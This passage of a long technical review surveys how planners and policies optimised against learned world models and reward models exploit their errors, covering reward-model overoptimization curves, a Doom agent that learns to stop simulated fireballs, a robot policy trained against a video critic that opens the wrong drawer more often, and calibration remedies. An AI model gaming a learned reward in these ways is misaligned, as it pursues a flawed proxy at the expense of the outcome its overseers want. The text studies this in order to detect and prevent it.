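| Corrected labels, no penalty | 0.82 |

The penalty did not significantly help the planners with low adversarial rates, and some did worse with it. Success fell from 0.67 to 0.52 on PushT with JEPA-WM, and from 1.00 to 0.92 on PointMaze with DINO-WM. On Reacher, where forces on the joints do not simply add up within a block, success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate first, on about 50 problems. This is easy in a simulator but would be laborious with a physical robot, because someone would have to return it to the same starting position for every plan.

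### Does more planning usually hurt?

Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, varied the amount of search at a single decision. The task, PushT, requires a robot to bring a T-shaped block and its own pusher to target positions. Chen replayed the first ten commands of an episode exactly, gave the next decision 4, 8 or 12 rounds of search, and gave every later decision 8. Across eight scenes and two world models, 4 rounds produced 9 successes out of 16, 8 rounds produced 8, and 12 rounds produced 7.

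All the changes in outcome happened in one scene. Going from 4 updates to 12 lowered the predicted cost there from 19.7 to 10.3 with one model and from 21.7 to 7.5 with the other, but both times the better-scoring plan led to failure. The extra updates turned none of the failing episodes into successes, but one scene out of eight is too few to show how often more search does harm. Chen also notes that later decisions may have contributed to the failures.

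In other experiments, more search helped or made no difference. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) reports a 96% success rate on PushT with both 8 and 30 rounds of the cross-entropy method. The sufficient budget found by its procedure was 3.3% of the full search for one combination of model and task, and 80% for another. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compares 5 rounds of 64 candidates with 30 rounds of 300. With JEPA-WM, the larger search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4% on PushT, from 61.8% to 77.1% on PointMaze and from 27.1% to 73.6% on Wall.

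These gains are compatible with the decline that Tian and colleagues measured, because comparing two search budgets cannot reveal a peak between them. Success on Wall could have peaked above 73.6% before the thirtieth round. Zhang and Li also tested DINO-WM on Wall and got 64.6% with the larger search, compared with 39% in Tian and colleagues' test. But Zhang and Li used a version that JEPA-WM's developers had trained for comparison, so the two results are for different predictors.

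Zhang and Li also executed every candidate in the last round. After the small search on PointMaze, the candidate with the best score succeeded in 56% of episodes, and a randomly chosen one succeeded in 34%. After the large search, the figures were 76% and 77%. The score had guided the search to a good region but no longer distinguished better plans from worse ones there. This agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding that differences in predicted cost late in the search are mostly error.

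Wrong predictions cause only some of these errors. Zhang and Li replaced the predicted final state with the state the simulator reached, and measured its distance to the goal image in the same way. This removed most of the shortfall between the chosen candidate and the best one on PointMaze, but little of it on PushT. A perfect world model would still have ranked PushT plans poorly, because distance to the goal image is a poor measure of success in that task.

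A robot can often recover from a bad plan by executing part of it, looking again and replanning. In Zhang and Li's PointMaze test with the large search, replanning raised success from 77.1% to 91.0%. A robot can therefore succeed in most episodes even if many of its plans are bad. But someone who designs a protein or renovates a house may get only one attempt.

### Errors that stay the same from round to round

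Song and Lee (2026), in *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error*, separated the effect of an error's size from the effect of its persistence. They reduced the computation needed to run a world model by rounding its internal numbers coarsely. Ordinary rounding gives the same error whenever the model scores the same plan, so a plan that benefits from the error in one round of search benefits again in the next. They compared ordinary rounding with random rounding, which has a somewhat larger error that they could either hold fixed or redraw.

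The table shows the average drop in success across the 19 combinations of robot task and rounding precision where ordinary rounding hurt performance. In every random version shown, all candidates share the same random draw.

| Rounding | Average loss of success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.6 |
| Random, fixed for the whole episode | 50.1 |
| Random, fixed for one decision | 34.9 |
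| Random, redrawn each time the model runs | 4.0 |

The random versions have errors of the same size, so the difference between 50.1 and 4.0 must come from the errors persisting. Redrawing did not help with a single round of search, but with 12 rounds the damage was at most 11% with redrawing and at least 43% with ordinary rounding.

The pattern was weaker in a second set of tasks, where redrawing removed at least half the damage in only 5 of 12 cases and made one case worse. Still, the experiment helps explain why extra rounds can be more harmful than extra candidates. An ordinary trained predictor is a fixed function, so the same errors affect the search in every round.

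In an early case of the same problem, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a world model on 10,000 recorded plays of a scene from the video game Doom by a player that moved at random. They then trained an agent entirely inside the model. Its score was the number of time steps it survived while monsters threw fireballs at it, up to a maximum of 2,100. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting or put out fireballs as they formed, which isn't possible in the real game.

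Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust the randomness of the model's predictions with a setting called temperature. They trained an agent at each setting and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moves at random scores 210 in the real game, so the agents with near-perfect scores inside the model had learned nothing useful. The table doesn't isolate exploitation, though. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never shot, no matter what the agent did, so an agent could score highly without exploiting the model. The table also varies the predictor rather than the search strength.

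### Measuring search with KL divergence

A language model gives each possible answer y to a question some probability π₀(y). Search changes these probabilities to π(y), because high-scoring answers become more likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of the change:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

It is zero if search changes nothing. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

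For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence has an exact formula if no two answers tie. Let u be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the ratio π/π₀ is nuⁿ⁻¹ and

KL = log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of log u for the winner is −1/n. For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. It is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and only 10 for n = 60,000.

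Best-of-n therefore stays close to its original distribution, even with a huge number of candidates. In the idealised example of the cross-entropy method above, 30 rounds move the search more than 1,000 nats from that distribution, but best-of-n with the same total of 9,000 plans moves it only 8.1. A larger KL does not necessarily mean a larger gain, because a change of wording can increase KL without affecting the predicted or true value.

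### The gold-model experiments of 2022

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used KL to measure search strength in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to rate answers at every level of search would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true values. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller predictors, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons. They then searched for answers that those predictors rated highly.

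They searched in two ways, with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself in many small steps so that it produces higher-scoring answers. With d = √KL, the gold score rose and then fell along these fitted curves, measured from the average score without search:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the predictor and the search method. Broadly, α is the initial rate of gain and β determines how soon the losses offset the gains. Larger predictors had smaller values of β, so they withstood more search.

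Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak:

| Search method | Distance d at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | twice the peak distance |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β exp(α/β − 1) | about 2.7 times the peak distance |

With best-of-n, the gold score declines very gradually after its peak. If it peaked at n = 1,000, it would return to its starting level at four times the KL, or about 24 nats, which takes roughly 50 billion candidates, more than anyone would sample. In practice, sampling too many candidates is more likely to waste computation and slightly lower the gold score than to erase the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can go much further past its peak because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

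Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from searches with up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the results well for up to 60,000. The curves describe averages over many questions, and individual questions can behave differently. One question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest predicted score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer among 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, although its predicted score was much higher. The top answer among 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

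The riddle also shows a weakness of the method, because the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge. The experiment measures how far a small model departs from a larger one, so any mistake they share counts as a gain. Shared mistakes are plausible because both kinds of model had the same GPT-3 architecture. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that a gold model cannot capture the gap between what people's ratings reward and what people actually want.

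In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same hump in methods that train a chatbot directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and varied how far each could move from its starting point. Quality first rose with the allowed distance and then fell. Models allowed to move far often reached their best quality after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these results well, but GPT-4 judged the summaries, so the measure of true quality was again a model's judgement.

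### Questions with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming problems avoid this weakness because a program can check whether an answer is right. Yano and colleagues used 10,000 recorded answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They scored the answers with six reward models and simulated best-of-n searches of different sizes.

As the number of candidates grew, the chance that at least one answer was correct rose quickly. The accuracy of the selected answer often rose more slowly or levelled off, and in some cases it fell. Correct answers had higher average scores, but in most settings the scores of wrong answers were more spread out, and when that is true, a large search eventually favours wrong answers. A decline in true value is therefore not just a product of using one model to judge another, but it isn't inevitable, since accuracy rose steadily on some of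 the datasets.

Yano and colleagues used their formula to decide when to stop searching. Their method splits the scores into a high group and a low group, treats the high group as correct answers and the low group as wrong ones, and estimates when more search will become harmful. For the reward model with the most frequent declines in accuracy, stopping at that point improved accuracy on the affected datasets and required fewer candidates. Stopping did not improve accuracy where more search was still helping, and the method depends on correct answers usually being in the high group.

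### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but had no neat formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their predictors were hardly better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula. In their theory, the true scores of answers follow a normal distribution with spread σ, the predictor learns from M comparisons, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given question. If the search moves at most K nats, the average gain in true score is at most

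σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms set separate limits on the gain, one from the search and one from the data. A search that moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect predictor. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the question, and the data give no reason to prefer any answer outside this relevant group. Once K passes the second term, further search cannot raise the limit on the gain.

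Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons allow about ten times as many candidates. Methods that reach a larger K need far more comparisons. If p = 1, doubling the permitted K means roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Even going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

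The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and predictors with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and best-of-n searches went up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new questions. Each predictor's peak was its highest gold score at any n. For the smallest predictors, a constant plus a multiple of √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The pattern persisted with enough noise to reverse a third of the comparisons.

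The support for the recommended amount of search is less direct, because the fits concern the height of the peak rather than its location. The theory also assumes a predictor that makes the best possible use of its data, so extra search against it would bring no further gain but would not lower the average true value. With real predictors, too much search can lower it, and the formula does not give the size of that loss.

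## Why can good accuracy on past data fail to warn?

Test-set accuracy is an average over examples that resemble the training data. A planner compares its own proposals with one another, so the predictor helps only if it ranks them roughly correctly.

The two can differ even if the predictor's errors are no larger on the proposals than on past data. Suppose sale prices in the homeowner's town have a standard deviation of $200,000 and the price model's errors have one of $40,000. The correlation between predicted and true prices is then 0.98. If prices and errors are normally distributed, the share of pairs that the model orders correctly is

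c = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation. That gives 94% for pairs of past sales. Now the planner compares renovation packages for a single house, and their true effects on the price have a standard deviation of only $20,000. If the errors vary as much between packages as between houses, the correlation drops to 0.45 and the share to 65%.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in robot control, a model's accuracy at predicting the next step does not always correlate with how well a robot performs when it uses the model. Tien, He and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap for reward models, which they trained on 52,326 comparisons of behaviour. The models classified test pairs accurately, but policies optimised against them earned very little true reward. Those policies still scored higher on the learned rewards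 than policies optimised for the true reward did.

### A planner that searches on learned preferences

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the problem in a simulator that reports the true return, which is the total reward over an episode. Their predictor is a small neural network that learns from pairs of short recordings, each with a label for the better one. It assigns a score to every moment, and training fits the scores to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model:

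Pr(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(R_B − R_A)),

where R is a recording's total score. Bakshi and Bose kept 10% of the pairs as a test set.

The planner is MPPI, the averaging method that Tian and colleagues also tested. At each time step, it starts from the plan of a cloned policy, a controller trained to imitate recorded behaviour. It adds random noise to that plan to make 256 proposals of 20 actions each. It weights each proposal by exp(Ĵ/λ), where Ĵ is the proposal's predicted return, then executes the first action of the weighted average and plans again. Lowering the temperature λ makes the search harder. Gentle search uses λ = 3 and hard search uses λ = 0.01. In the main experiments, the planner uses the simulator to compute where each plan leads, so the predictor's scores are the only learned part of the forecast.

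Crowd workers labelled pairs for two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of pairs, respectively. A deliberately noisy program labelled pairs for a simulated arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window, and it was right 86–88% of the time. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred drawer and plate pairs themselves, without seeing the true returns.

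The table shows the average true return:

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 program labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search with the true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

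Test-set accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.97 throughout. The worst result came from the human drawer labels, where hard search scored 76% below the cloned policy. Hard search left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in all 10.

Hopper is weak evidence of exploitation because its return fell even when the search used the true reward, from 575 under gentle search to 396 under hard search. This happened because the robot tends to fall over after the 20 steps that a plan covers. On the other tasks in the table, hard search with the true reward beat the cloned policy.

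Search against a learned predictor sometimes helped. On the window task, hard search scored 375–392 whatever the number of labels tried, compared with 295 without search. With 2,000 program labels instead of 500, hard search also became safe on the drawer task (948, compared with 899 for gentle search). On the plate task, the extra labels did not help, and return still fell from 977 to 319.

### The pairs that people could not decide

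The predictor trained on human drawer labels had the highest test-set accuracy, 0.97, but was the worst to plan with. The labeller answered "can't tell" for 55 of the 300 pairs and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest.

Bakshi and Bose traced the failure to those 55 pairs. When they relabelled all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and dropping 55 pairs at random did no harm. When they kept only the pairs the person had decided, also labelled by true return, the drawer never opened. So correct labels were not enough without the close comparisons. This fits the renovation example, since the planner's proposals are noisy copies of one plan and many are nearly tied.

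Human labels sometimes did better than program labels. On the plate task, hard search scored 1,066 with human labels and 499 with program labels for the same pairs. Its score fell to 681 with a larger set of 500 human labels.

### Accuracy on the planner's own proposals

Bakshi and Bose next compared predicted and true returns for the 256 proposals at states along the cloned policy's route. The drawer predictor with 500 program labels had a test-set accuracy of 0.88, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return on the proposals. The Hopper predictor's correlation with true reward at individual steps of the past data was only 0.08, but its correlation with true return on the proposals was 0.66. The planner has to choose among these proposals. By the formula above, the Hopper predictor orders about 73% of pairs of them correctly, while the drawer predictor orders about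 52% correctly, which is little better than chance.

The correlation on proposals also indicates what a little search will do. With d = √KL, measured here between the planner's weights and equal weights, the gain for small d is approximately

√2 × ρ × σ_J × d,

where σ_J is the spread of the proposals' true returns. The predicted slope was within 6% of the measured one in 11 of 13 settings. For larger d, returns roughly followed ad − bd², the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. HalfCheetah peaked near d = 1.2, about as far as choosing the best of ten moves. Returns on the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels fell from the start.

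Hard search can be unsafe even when the correlation is good at the cloned policy's states, because search leads the robot to other states. The predictor ranked proposals less accurately at those states in every exploited setting except HalfCheetah. A check therefore has to include states that the planner reaches.

States unlike the training data did not alone reliably signal that search would fail. On the window task, most states were unlike the training data even without search, and search still helped. The noise used to create proposals lowered true return there by only 0.33 standard deviations, and selection then raised it by 0.7–1.0. On the other tasks, the noise lowered it by 0.7–2.2, and selection recovered only part of that loss.

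A predictor that scored camera images had a test-set accuracy of 0.87 on the drawer, almost the same as the ordinary predictor's 0.88, but hard search opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs with it, compared with 11 of 20 with the ordinary predictor. Best-of-n selection had the same weakness with 500 labels. Choosing the best of 16 noisy actions scored 530 on the drawer, whereas a single noisy action scored 755. With 2,000 labels, selection beat the single action at every n.

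### How far a predicted gain can be wrong

Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on the difference between predicted and true gain. Let wᵢ be the factor by which the planner changes the weight of proposal i, so that wᵢ = 1 for every proposal means no search. With N proposals, the distance moved is

s = √[(1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)²].

If σₑ is the standard deviation of the predictor's error across the proposals, then

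|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σₑ × s.

Both gains are relative to giving every proposal equal weight. The difference between them is the average of (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē), where wᵢ is the weight on proposal i, eᵢ is the error on it, and ē is the average error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds that average by the spread of the weights times the spread of the errors.

A planner that divides its weight equally among the best k of N proposals moves a distance of √(N/k − 1). Picking a single plan from 256 gives √255, or about 16. The number is so large because one big error adds little to the spread, σₑ. If the predictor is exactly right about 255 plans and overrates the other by 16 points, σₑ is only about 1, but a planner that picks the overrated plan is wrong by 16. This is the worst case; the winner's curse among 256 equally good plans with independent normal errors averages about 2.8σₑ.

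The next table applies the bound to 256 proposals whose predicted returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1:

| Proposals sharing the weight | Distance s | Predicted gain | Gain guaranteed if σₑ is below | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 1.27 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 1.97 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

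Harder search increases the distance faster than it increases the predicted gain, so it requires a better predictor. A correlation of 0.07 is far too low for any of these rows.

For a known σₑ, Bakshi and Bose derive the weights with the best guarantee:

wᵢ = max(0, (Ĵᵢ − b)/λ),

where the cutoff b makes the weights average 1 and λ satisfies λs = σₑ. These are called χ² weights. They rise in a straight line above the cutoff, so they favour the top plan less strongly than exponential weights do. If σₑ is at least as large as the spread of the predicted returns, no choice guarantees a gain and the best option is not to search.

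### Calibration with 100 pairs

In practice σₑ is unknown. The disagreement among five predictors underestimated it by a factor of up to 2.8, because predictors trained on the same labels share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead estimate it from the planner's own proposals:

1. An evaluator ranks 100 pairs of proposals.
2. Let c be the share that the predictor orders in the same way.
3. Estimate the correlation as ρ̂ = sin(π(c − ½)), which reverses the formula for the share of correct pairs.
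4. If ρ̂ is zero or negative, give every proposal equal weight.
5. Otherwise, set σₑ at each time step to √(1 − ρ̂²) times the spread of the predicted returns, and use the weights above.

For example, if the predictor gets 60 of the 100 pairs right, ρ̂ is 0.31 and σₑ is 95% of the spread. With only 100 pairs, the standard error of c is about 0.05, which gives ρ̂ a standard error of about 0.16. The rule therefore can't reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.07 from zero.

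In the main test, the evaluator ranked the pairs by true return. Bakshi and Bose drew five separate sets of 100 pairs per task and compared the rule with other remedies, all of them under hard search except the automatic temperature:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 program labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
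| No remedy | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Mean of five predictors minus their disagreement | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| χ² weights on the mean of five predictors | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| χ² weights with an automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The calibrated rule succeeded in all 50 runs of each arm task in the table. With the human drawer labels, the rule did not search after calibration on any of the sets, and no other remedy in the table performed nearly as well.

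The rule prevented disasters, but it was also cautious and gave up some of the available gain on the window task. In four of the five columns, the cloned policy scored higher on its own, so a user would mostly have done better on these tasks not to plan at all. Part of the shortfall comes from averaging noisy proposals, which lowers the drawer score from 898 to 852 even without search.

Subtracting the disagreement among predictors worked well on the drawer with program labels but hardly at all with human labels. Bakshi and Bose suggest, but have not proven, that this is because the planner failed in two different ways. With program labels, it moved the arm to an unvisited corner where the predictors disagreed. With human labels, it kept choosing plans that looked good but did not hold up after replanning, and the predictors agreed about those plans.

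New labels from the planner's own episodes helped most. The planner first ran with a drawer predictor trained on 250 past pairs, and its episodes supplied another 250 pairs for training. Hard search then scored 834, compared with 504 when the predictor was trained on 500 past pairs. Subtracting the predictors' disagreement as well raised the score to 975, above the cloned policy's score.

### When the evaluator shares the predictor's mistakes

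A real robot has no access to true returns, so a person would have to rank the 100 pairs. Bakshi and Bose each did this for the drawer task, using a predictor trained on the labels of one of them. When the person who had provided those labels also ranked the calibration pairs, the rule relied on the predictor, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other person's rankings, the rule allowed very little search, and the drawer opened in all 10.

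The calibration measures agreement between the predictor and the evaluator. Suppose the predictor scores plans by J + e and the evaluator ranks them by J + u, where J is the true return and e and u are their respective errors. If the errors are unrelated, the evaluator's errors lower the agreement and make the rule more cautious. But if both overrate a plan in which the hand pulls near the handle without touching it, they agree on that plan, and the rule treats their shared error as accuracy.

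Ties made this worse, because both authors called about 70% of the pairs ties and presumably decided only the easier ones, which inflates the agreement. A correction for ties restored success in all 10 runs even with the first author's rankings, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from shared mistakes and how much from ties.

The human results depend on two people, both authors, and most of the averages are over only 10 runs. All the tasks are simulated, and the predictors are small. The mathematical guarantee covers only the choice among proposals at one state, not the whole episode, and it holds provided the estimate of σₑ is not too low.

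### Common failures can hide a rare one

An average can also mislead when it is measured on the right policy's behaviour. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Robometer, a model that scores camera recordings of robots, on the task of opening the middle drawer. Among the initial policy's attempts, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failed attempt had opened the wrong drawer.

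The overall figure is a weighted average:

A = mA_wrong + (1 − m)A_other,

where m is the share of failures that open the wrong drawer. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts and failed in some other way in 68.7%, so m is about 0.17. The model's good performance on the other failures, about 0.91, dominates the result.

Training the policy against Robometer raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised its rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6 points. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% initially, 24.2% after Robometer training, and 10.0% after training on task completion.

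Opening the wrong drawer became more common because it scored far above the many attempts that achieved little; it did not need to score higher than success. Luo and colleagues used this to design a check that needs only the initial policy's attempts. It tests whether any type of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. Before training on a second task, they used the check to predict which of three arrangements of cubes would be exploited. The robot's rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they predicted and did not rise in the other two. However, someone has to identify the type of failure before the check can be applied.

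### One-step accuracy of world models

Developers often choose the world model that predicts the next step most accurately. Cheung and He (2026) tested this practice with LeWM in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance in JEPA World Models*. They trained LeWM for five more passes through its data, with three random seeds, and converted its predictions into physical positions to measure the error. They then planned with the cross-entropy method.

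On PushT, the first pass reduced the error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four passes reduced the error by a further 11%, but success stayed between 93.6% and 94.7%. Across the 15 models saved after the first pass, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. On TwoRoom, the error fell by 93%, while success changed by −0.7 percentage points (interval −4.2 to +3.1).

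A ceiling on success doesn't fully explain the flat result. On PushT problems that began in parts of the workspace with little training data, success started at 80% and also stopped improving after the first pass. But the 15 models differed little in accuracy, and Cheung and He estimate that an evaluation on 50 problems can't detect differences smaller than about 4–7 points. On Cube, an unchanged model's success ranged from 58% to 84% depending on the random seed. The experiment gives no reason to choose between two good models based on a small difference in one-step error, but a large improvement to a poor model could still help. A low average error can also hide a systematic flaw, as it did with the mislabelled positions in the Wall task.

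### Which validation metric should a designer use?

In *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models*, Beckham, Piché and colleagues (2022) compared five possible replacements for ordinary test-set accuracy in design problems. They trained generators to produce a design for a requested value y. To test whether a generator could go beyond its training data, they trained it only on lower-value designs and kept the best designs for the validation set. They trained a separate validation model on both sets.

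One metric was the validation model's average score for the generated designs. Another, agreement, was the average of (f̂_valid(x) − y)², where x is the design generated for a requested value y. A third, Fréchet distance, measured how much the generated designs differed as a group from the validation set. Beckham and colleagues trained many generators with different settings and checked which metric best tracked the designs' true value. Over seven combinations of task and generator type, agreement came first in three, Fréchet distance in two, the validation model's score in one, and the generator's own training loss, computed on the validation set, in one. For one of the four tasks, the "true" values came from another trained model.

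The advantage of agreement depended on the generator. In an earlier version of the study, Beckham and colleagues reported that agreement's rank correlation with true value was −0.62 for one generator type on a robot-design task, while no other metric's correlation was stronger than −0.23 (lower is better for each metric, so a strong negative correlation is good). With the other generator type, all four metrics had correlations of about −0.9. Beckham (2025) later pointed out in *reflecting on past work* that the study measured these correlations on the same data it used to choose the best metric, so the choice was subject to the winner's curse.

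Later work favours metrics based on ranking. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, trained five kinds of predictor with eight random seeds each and tested them on high-value designs excluded from training. They ranked the predictors by squared error and by the quality of the final design. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.23 on a robot-design task and −0.24 on a DNA task. When they replaced squared error with a metric that compares the predictor's top k designs with the true top k, for every k, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.52.

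A predictor that doubles every true value has a large squared error but still picks the best design, so ranking can matter more than accuracy. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) adds that training on squared error uses some of the model's capacity on low-value designs that are irrelevant to the search. But the designs in Tan and colleagues' test came from an existing dataset, so even a good ranking of them doesn't show whether the model ranks the planner's own proposals correctly.

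The choice of test examples also matters for chatbots. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) measured the accuracy of reward models on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, and on examples from the data used to train the chatbot. Accuracy on the benchmark was a much poorer guide to which reward model would produce the better chatbot, and it correlated negatively with the chatbot's improvement. That improvement was measured by another reward model's score.

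## Can the model that chose a plan also measure its benefit?

A planner's user usually wants to know how much a plan will gain. The predictor's own score is the easiest estimate to get, but relying on it is circular because the errors that made the planner prefer the plan also affect the score.

Suppose an agency has to place two refugees in two towns with room for one each. Each refugee really has a 40% chance of finding work in either town, but the predictor is slightly wrong:

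| | Predicted chance in Northtown | Predicted chance in Southtown | True chance in either town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| Yusuf | 35% | 45% | 40% |

The predictor's errors average zero. The planner sends Amina to Northtown and Yusuf to Southtown, and the predictor gives an expected employment rate of 45%. It would have given 40% under random placement, but the apparent gain of five points is entirely error.

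A rule that assigns an option to each person is called a policy. If policy π gives person i, with characteristics xᵢ, the option π(xᵢ), then self-grading gives

(1/N) Σ f̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + (1/N) Σ e(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)).

The first term on the right is the policy's true value, and the second is the predictor's average error on the options the policy chose. Test-set accuracy does not measure the second term.

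### How common is self-grading?

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) surveys articles from 2015–2024 in *Management Science*, a leading journal on quantitative decision-making. A keyword search returned 875 articles. The researchers used the language model GPT-5.2 to screen the titles and abstracts for papers that fitted a model to data, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. They then read the 111 papers that passed the screen and kept 55.

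Of the 55 papers, 53 used a model to estimate the improvement. In 35 of those, it was the same model that had chosen the policy, and the rest generally used the same type of model with re-estimated parameters. Most of the papers were about pricing and other revenue decisions (24) or healthcare (16). Only nine reported a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of those intervals accounted for an optimiser having selected the policy.

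The survey covers only papers from one journal whose abstracts announced a gain, so the 96% doesn't describe research on data-driven decisions in general. The figure also measures how often papers used a method of evaluation, not how often their results were false. Some of the 53 policies may work as well as their authors reported.

### Four defences of the practice

Many of the papers did not justify grading a policy with a model. Bastani and colleagues examine four justifications that researchers do give.

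**Accuracy.** The most common argument, in 25 papers, was that the model predicts well. Nineteen papers reported stable results after refitting the model to different subsets of the data, and seven reported that the model was calibrated (if it gives a group of people a 30% chance of success, about 30% of them succeed). All of these measures are averages over past decisions.

In an example from Bastani and colleagues, a treatment's dose runs from 0 to 1. The benefit rises steadily to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data on randomly chosen doses fits a straight line through the origin. The line is the same on every sample, and its typical error is only about 6. But its highest prediction, 99.5, is at a dose of 1, where the true benefit is zero. Such an abrupt drop is contrived, but a model with dozens of inputs has many more places where a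 large error can go unnoticed.

If placement officers had sent the most employable refugees to Northtown, a model might attribute their success to the town. Random assignment prevents this error but not the others a model can make, as in the dose example, where the past doses were also random.

The straight line failed because it cannot follow the drop. A more flexible model, such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees, could follow it with enough data. But a flexible model will also fit the noise in its data unless it is restrained by regularisation, which typically pulls uncertain estimates towards zero or an average. This introduces other errors, mainly where records are scarce.

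In **sample splitting**, the analyst trains one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to grade it. This fully removes the part of the error that comes from random noise. For the bettor who expected to win 75 cents on a fair coin, three new tosses would on average give the correct estimate of 50 cents. The most thorough version needs four samples: one to train the choosing model, one to optimise the policy, one to train the grading model and one to do the grading.

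Sample splitting doesn't remove an error that both models share. If the 45% for Amina in Northtown came from a few lucky cases in the records, the estimate from a model trained on other records is as likely to be too low as too high. If it came from the way the model handles people like Amina, the second model will probably make the same error. Sample splitting is enough in an experiment that compares average results under a few treatments, because each average is an unbiased estimate. It may not be enough when a policy chooses a treatment for each person, since the analyst then needs a model to estimate how each person would respond.

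### A case where all four defences hold

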